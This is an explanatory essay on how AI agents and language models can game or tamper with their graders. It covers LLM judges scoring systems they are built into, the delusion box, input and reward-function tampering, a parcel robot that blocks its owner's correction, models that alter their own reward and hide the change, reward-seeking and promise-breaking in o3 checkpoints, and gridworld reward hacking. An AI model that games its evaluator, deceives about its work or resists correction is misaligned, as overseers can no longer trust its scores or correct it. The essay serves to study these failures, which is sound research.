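A model can end up grading its own work without anyone intending it. Retrieval systems, which search for documents and often write an answer from them, are a common case. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* points out that developers use language models to rank these systems against each other and also build similar judges into them. A judge inside a system might reorder search results, or filter or label training data.

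Suppose a search returns 100 passages, of which 60 are relevant. A judge correctly accepts all 60 but also accepts 10 irrelevant ones. A system that uses this judge as a filter keeps those 70 passages. When the same judge later scores the system, it accepts all 70 again and gives a perfect score, although only 60 of them (86%) are relevant. The score is perfect because the filter has already removed every passage the judge would reject.

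A system can learn a proxy for its judge's criteria without containing the exact model that will score it. RankZephyr and RankVicuna, two language models that reorder search results, use the same signal an LLM evaluator would use. Some systems that write answers do something similar with "nuggets", short facts that a good answer should contain. A high score may then show mainly that the proxy is close to the judge's criteria. The problem gets worse if developers know or can predict the judge's prompt or its list of nuggets, because they can then tune a system to score almost perfectly. A fairer test would keep those details hidden and use more than one method of scoring.

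### Training judges on their mistakes

Developers can also look for a judge's mistakes and train it not to repeat them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) did this in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, using a method called REFORM. They applied it to reward models trained on human comparisons rather than to a model grading itself, but both can give a high score to a bad answer.

REFORM uses the reward model to guide the search for its own errors:

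1. The program picks the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model most strongly prefers the better answer.
2. For each pair, a language model trained to favour bad answers writes a new one. At every step, the program chooses from the likeliest next tokens the one with the highest value of r + α log π, where r is the reward model's score for the text so far, π is the token's probability, and α sets how much fluency matters.
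3. If the finished answer scores higher than the good answer in the original pair, it counts as a mistake.
4. A similar search produces good answers that score too low.
5. The developers add the mistakes to the data, with the correct preference, and train a new reward model.

This added only 4,253 comparisons to a data set of 42,537 from Anthropic. Pathmanathan and Huang then altered test answers in four ways, by padding them, repeating harmful phrases, and capitalising or misspelling harmful words. These changes generally reduced the new model's accuracy less than the old one's, although the new model did slightly worse with capital letters.

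Accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second data set. These drops are small, about three and nine of the 512 test pairs in each set. But the repaired reward model's choices still differed from people's on about a third of ordinary comparisons.

Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that their result always holds. The search can't list every possible mistake, and it finds examples without explaining what causes them. It also depends on knowing which answers are bad. A model trained to prefer harmful answers will usually produce one, so the program can label its output without anyone checking it. A polished solution with an arithmetic error is harder to label without the correct answer, and Zhou's judges missed errors of this kind.

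Another approach is to supervise a judge's reasons as well as its final verdict. Some judges list criteria, assess the answers on each one and then choose a winner. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that such a judge may choose its verdicts on the criteria to match the winner it has picked. If only the final choice earns reward, the judge can earn full reward with unsupported reasons. The paper proposes a separate model, trained on a stronger judge's assessments, that checks one criterion at a time. The judge earns reward for the share of its verdicts on the criteria that agree with this checker, so agreement on four out of five earns 0.8.

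Developers freeze the checker before the judge starts training, so that training can't push both toward the same mistakes. But the judge keeps generating new criteria, and the checker may be unreliable on criteria unlike those it was trained on.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* argues that a judge should also express how likely it is to be right. About 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be correct, and this should remain true as the model in training changes. The second requirement is harder to meet, because a judge can be well calibrated on the answers a model writes now and badly wrong about the ones it learns to write later. Developers therefore need to keep checking a sample against correct answers throughout training.

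## Would an agent tamper with its own evaluator?

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let each rat stimulate its own brain with a small current by pressing a lever. The rats pressed it again and again. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) reports that the rats quickly became addicted and even forgot to eat and sleep. Doctors have seen similar effects in people treated with electrodes for mental illness.

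The electrode's current met no bodily need, so under the drive formula from earlier it should have produced no reward. Saccharin makes an animal misjudge what it has eaten, but the electrode acts directly on the reward signal. A language model that writes its own grade can change its reward in a similarly direct way.

### The delusion box

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked which kinds of agent would take such a shortcut deliberately. In their thought experiment, everything the agent observes passes through a "delusion box", which the agent can program to show whatever it likes. They considered four kinds of highly capable agent:

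- An agent that maximises reward uses the box, because the reward reaches it as part of what it observes. It programs the box to show the highest reward at every step.
- An agent that pursues a goal, where success means making a certain observation, uses the box to produce that observation.
- An agent that tries to predict its next observation programs the box to show the same thing forever, and is then always right.
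- An agent that seeks knowledge of the world has no reason to stay in the box, because it already knows what the box will show.

The first three agents score themselves on something the box can supply. A language model rewarded for its own confidence is most like the third. If it collapses into answering 0 to every question, that answer is somewhat like an unchanging picture from the box, because both are easy to predict. The fourth agent resembles one with an information-gain bonus. It avoids the box, but it isn't designed to be useful to anyone.

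Everitt and colleagues point out that if an agent and its evaluator share a camera, covering the lens also blinds the agent, which may need to see to earn later rewards. Giving the evaluator a separate camera removes this restraint on tampering.

### Two places to tamper

Everitt and colleagues study tampering with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. This is a simplified version:

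```
action ──> state ──> observation ──> reward
  │                       ^             ^
  ├──> sensors ───────────┘             │
  └──> reward function ─────────────────┘
```

Designers want the agent to earn reward by changing the state of the world. The agent could instead tamper with its evaluator in two ways. In input tampering, it changes how the world appears to the reward function. In reward function tampering, it changes the rule that turns observations into reward, or corrupts the human feedback that trains the rule.

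Tampering with an evaluator's input or its rule is different from exploiting a badly chosen rule. A cleaning robot scored on how little mess its camera sees can earn a good score by facing the wall, with the camera working and the rule unaltered. Taping a picture of a clean floor over the lens would be input tampering.

In a causal diagram, an agent can have a reason to tamper with its sensors or reward function only if a path of arrows runs from its action, through one of them, to its reward. Such a path isn't enough to show that the agent has a reason to tamper, because the agent may be unable to use it or may gain nothing from it.

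Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward function tampering with a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive makes both rewarding and then collects them all.

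### Judging the future by the present reward function

One remedy is to change which reward function the agent uses when it plans. A standard agent at time k chooses actions to maximise

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state at a later time t and Θₜ is whatever reward function the agent will have by then. The alternative, which Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose, is to maximise

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

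where Θₖ is the function the agent has now. The agent still predicts what will happen, but it scores every predicted state with its present function.

Suppose a robot has ten steps left and earns 1 point for each parcel it delivers. It can deliver one parcel per step, or it can spend the first step rewriting its reward function to give 5 points per step for doing nothing, and then stand still.

| Plan | Reward the robot would receive | Value by its present function |
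|---|---|---|
| Deliver ten parcels | 10 | 10 |
| Rewrite the function, then stand still | 45 | 0 |

A robot that maximises future reward rewrites its reward function, while a robot that judges plans by its present function delivers the parcels. The second robot also knows that tampering would bring in 45 points, but it does not count those points because no parcels would arrive.

However, this can give an agent a reason to resist correction. Suppose the owner will change the function after the first step so that it rewards delivering medicine instead of parcels. The robot could spend that step blocking the change. If it foresees that it would otherwise switch to medicine, it expects to deliver nine parcels by blocking the change and one by allowing it, so blocking is better by its present function.

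Everitt and colleagues describe a second version that plans as if it will always keep its present reward function, even though it may not. This robot expects ten parcels if it ignores the owner and nine if it spends a step on blocking, so it lets the change happen. In the grid, the first agent avoids the user and gathers rocks forever, while the second passes the user, gets the correction and gathers diamonds. Which version designers choose depends on whether they worry more about accidental damage to the reward function or about losing the ability to change it.

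The proof rests on assumptions that may not hold in practice. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines can inspect the function, the agent may want to alter it to look more cooperative. The remedy also doesn't correct a function that was wrong from the start, and it doesn't stop input tampering, because the agent can get a high score from the current function by feeding it false inputs.

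For input tampering, Everitt and colleagues favour Bill Hibbard's idea of scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. In a second version of the grid, the agent can stick fake diamonds over its own view. This raises its score if the evaluator counts the diamonds in view, but not if the evaluator scores the agent's beliefs, as long as the agent remembers where the real diamonds are. The approach also requires that the evaluator interpret those beliefs correctly and that the agent be unable to gain by altering the model that produces them.

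Both remedies depend on the quality of the agent's world model, as did the evaluator that scored the cleaning robot's estimate of the whole room. A model-free agent has no world model to plan with. If it tampers once during exploration, it learns from the false reward as it would from any other reward, unless a separate program recomputes the reward with an untouched copy of the reward function.

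### Does training make an agent want reward?

This analysis concerns agents that choose actions to maximise reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training needn't produce such an agent. Reward only makes the agent more or less likely to repeat what it just did, so the network may learn habits that earned reward in the past without representing reward at all, let alone wanting it.

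Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts litter in a bin. This training strengthens the robot's habits of spotting and carrying litter. The robot may later learn what the button does. It could then predict that pressing the button itself would make it press the button more in future, and still have no interest in doing so, because nothing in its past made pressing the button attractive. In Byrnes's example, a person who has only read about cocaine is in a similar position.

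The policy-gradient formula includes only actions the agent has taken, so if the agent never tampers with its evaluator during training, no update directly rewards tampering.

But exploration can change that. If a model fails without tampering on all but one of its attempts at a hard task and gets full marks on that one by tampering, GRPO reinforces the tampering as strongly as it did the lone correct answer in the earlier example. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that exploration determines which behaviours and motivations the reward can act on. An exploration bonus may make an agent more likely to discover tampering.

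Language models can also arrive at tampering through reasoning instead of by chance. Their training data covers graders, tests and reinforcement learning, so they can infer that something is scoring them and reason about what it checks. If this reasoning helps on many kinds of task, training reinforces it. For example, if training covers 1,000 kinds of task, a trick that suits only one kind earns reward only when that kind comes up, while reasoning about the grader can earn reward on all of them.

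*Physics of RL* explores this with a toy mathematical model. In it, the less likely an AI model is to reason about reward at the start, the more varied its training must be before such reasoning prevails, but enough variety always makes up for a low starting probability. Real training may not behave this way. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour equally, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise.

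### Evidence from outside graders

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, was an early test of whether milder gaming leads to tampering. They trained a language model on a series of tasks where it could raise its score dishonestly, starting with flattery and progressing to more serious deception. They then put it in a setting where it could alter its own reward, which it had never practised. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model trained only to be helpful never altered its reward in 100,000 trials.

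A rate of 0.14% is low, and the researchers had built the series of tasks to encourage tampering. But the model tampered without ever having been rewarded for it, so an agent doesn't have to discover tampering by random exploration. At the same rate, a training run with a million attempts would contain about 1,400 cases for the reward to reinforce.

A more recent study examines a real training run. It is difficult to tell whether a model wants to do what its developers intend or only what the grader rewards, because both lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader is right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believe about the grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, worked in three steps:

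1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might reward double quotation marks while users prefer single ones.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on a set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared what they wrote.

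Suppose the first copy uses double quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap of 50 percentage points measures how much more the model follows the grader than the users. A model that ignored both would have a gap of zero. The documents described only what each authority rewards or prefers, not how AI systems behave, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other task sets, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. They attributed this to incomplete training of that version, since the original model already leaned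 toward the grader.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones, whether the grader conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other authorities, the gap changed comparatively little. The increase in following the grader was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

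The same method also works for testing honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but could then finish the work only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents said | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

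The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. The gap is more informative than the individual rates, because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint keep its promise more often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that merely reading so much about honesty contributed to this. A second task, where the model could falsify records, showed a similar pattern.

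Training that teaches a model to cheat has a stronger effect. The average gap in the grader's favour on one feature of coding style was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that had learned to reward-hack. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

These results count against any strong form of Turner's argument, in which trained models never come to care what the grader rewards. They are compatible with the weaker claim that models needn't come to care, and Højmark and colleagues cite Turner for that claim when they define reward-seeking. Their experiments measured how the late o3 checkpoint changed its own behaviour to suit the grader, which falls short of tampering with the grader. The two may be related, since o3 checkpoints looked for the grading program, or read it, in up to a third of attempts on tests meant to reveal reward-seeking.

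### Old tests in text form

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied both kinds of failure in simpler settings. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small test environments, into text that a language model can read. Several of these environments keep two scores: an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted.

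In one environment, a small delusion box, the agent should water tomato plants but can step on a square that makes every plant look watered. The table gives average scores for four models that were not trained on the task. The best possible scores are roughly 55 for observed reward and 15 for hidden reward.

| | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
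| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |

Three of the four models received credit for plants they hadn't watered, but this is weak evidence that they wanted to fool the evaluator. The prompt gave them only the grid, their own symbol and the available actions, and didn't mention watering, so they may have stepped on the square without knowing what it did. Good scores can also be misleading. In another environment in the set, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well on accepting shutdown, but only because it mistook the shutdown square for an item to collect.

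Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models with GRPO, though not on the tomato task. In one environment, the observed reward penalizes a shortcut only while a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward penalizes it every time. A 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. In a boat race that should reward completed laps, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to collect points without going round the track, reaching an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. Both scores were close to the minimum before training, so training on the observed reward produced the gap.

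The models settled on the first strategy that earned reward and never tried the safe one. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this but didn't prevent it. Giving the models a longer record of their past moves or crediting individual steps more precisely didn't help. This supports Turner's description of training as reinforcement of whatever the agent happened to do. But it isn't reassuring, because an agent that explores too little to discover tampering may also miss the behaviour its designers wanted. Neither training result involved tampering, since the models exploited flaws in the reward without altering the process that produced it.

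### Why does a trait become more common?

The o3 study shows that reward-seeking rose during training but not why. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 3, 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed the framework and tested it on several training set-ups and models. They want to replace verbal arguments about what training favours with measurements, and to find the pressures that make misaligned traits spread.

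The sharpening formula from earlier gives a rough idea of how such measurements could separate two causes of a rise in reasoning about the grader. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of attempts, those attempts all earn 0.8, the others all earn 0.5, and β is 1. The formula predicts that the share will rise to 0.1e^0.8 / (0.1e^0.8 + 0.9e^0.5), or about 13%. If both kinds of attempt earned the same, it would predict no change, so any rise would have to come from something else, such as updates that reward another habit and make reasoning about the grader more likely as a side effect. Closing loopholes in the grader would address a rise caused by higher scores but might do little about one caused by side effects.

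### Evidence from internal evaluators

In all the experiments described since the rats, the score came from outside the agent. It is reasonable to infer that a model that has learned to consider its grader would also do so when the grader is part of itself, and would find that grader easier to influence. But these studies didn't test that on a large model. The direct evidence comes from small systems, including the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the previous section that inflated their own grades.

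Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave a much simpler agent an internal evaluator and a way to tamper with it. The agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid within 640 steps. Its evaluator tracked three needs, to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slowly. The drive was the sum of their squares, 0.75 at the start, and the internal reward was any fall in the drive, as in homeostatic theory. The agent also earned a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal.

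Metoyer then made one of the agent's seven actions reset every need to zero. Using that action is input tampering, because it changes the needs that the reward function takes as input without changing the function itself.

An agent that tampers with its evaluator by resetting its needs cannot collect more internal reward than its starting drive of 0.75, however often it does so, because homeostatic rewards cancel as described earlier. Reaching the goal in 17 steps earns another 0.98. On all 200 sampled grid layouts, the best plan Metoyer found for an agent with the reset was to use it once or twice and still reach the goal.

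Across four training set-ups, agents with the reset action learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. In a second task, agents with the action learned in 0 of 20 runs, and agents without it learned in all 20. The table shows one of the four set-ups in more detail.

| Agent's reward | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| Task and internal reward, no reset | 20 of 20 |
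| Task and internal reward, free reset | 1 of 20 |
| The same, with each reset costing 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| The same, with each reset costing 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| The same, with each reset costing 1 | 20 of 20 |

The internal reward helped when the agent couldn't tamper with it, but was worse than no internal reward when the agent could. Metoyer claims the second result only for this set-up. With a different training setting, agents with only the task reward never learned the task, so agents that tampered couldn't do worse than them.

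Unlike the rats, these agents didn't use the reset compulsively. Their choices were still close to random after training, and when the needs grew slowly, they used the reset on 6% to 10% of steps, less than the 14% expected by chance. A likely explanation is that even occasional resets removed the signal that should have guided them. Once a reset had satisfied the need to pick things up, finding the key brought almost no reward. The agents usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one attempt in six.

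This result doesn't fully support either side of the argument. The agents found tampering by chance, as the reply to Turner predicts, but Metoyer had made it very easy to find by making it one of seven basic actions. The agents showed little sign of seeking it. The analysis of incentives also failed to reveal the danger, because the best policy under this reward still completes the task. A proof that an agent has no reason to abandon its task applies only if the agent finds the best policy, and these agents didn't.

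Metoyer's follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), tested whether a better choice of internal reward would help. An automated search trained agents with 240 candidate rewards and kept those that led to the fastest learning. The top reward helped on both tasks used in the search and on one new task. When Metoyer added a free reset, the agent's average success over training fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below the 0.29 that agents with no internal reward reached in separate runs.

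The search could not select against this weakness because none of its environments contained a reset. Natural selection had the same limitation, since rats' ancestors never encountered electrodes. Metoyer recommends that designers include any exploit they can anticipate in the environments they use to choose a reward.
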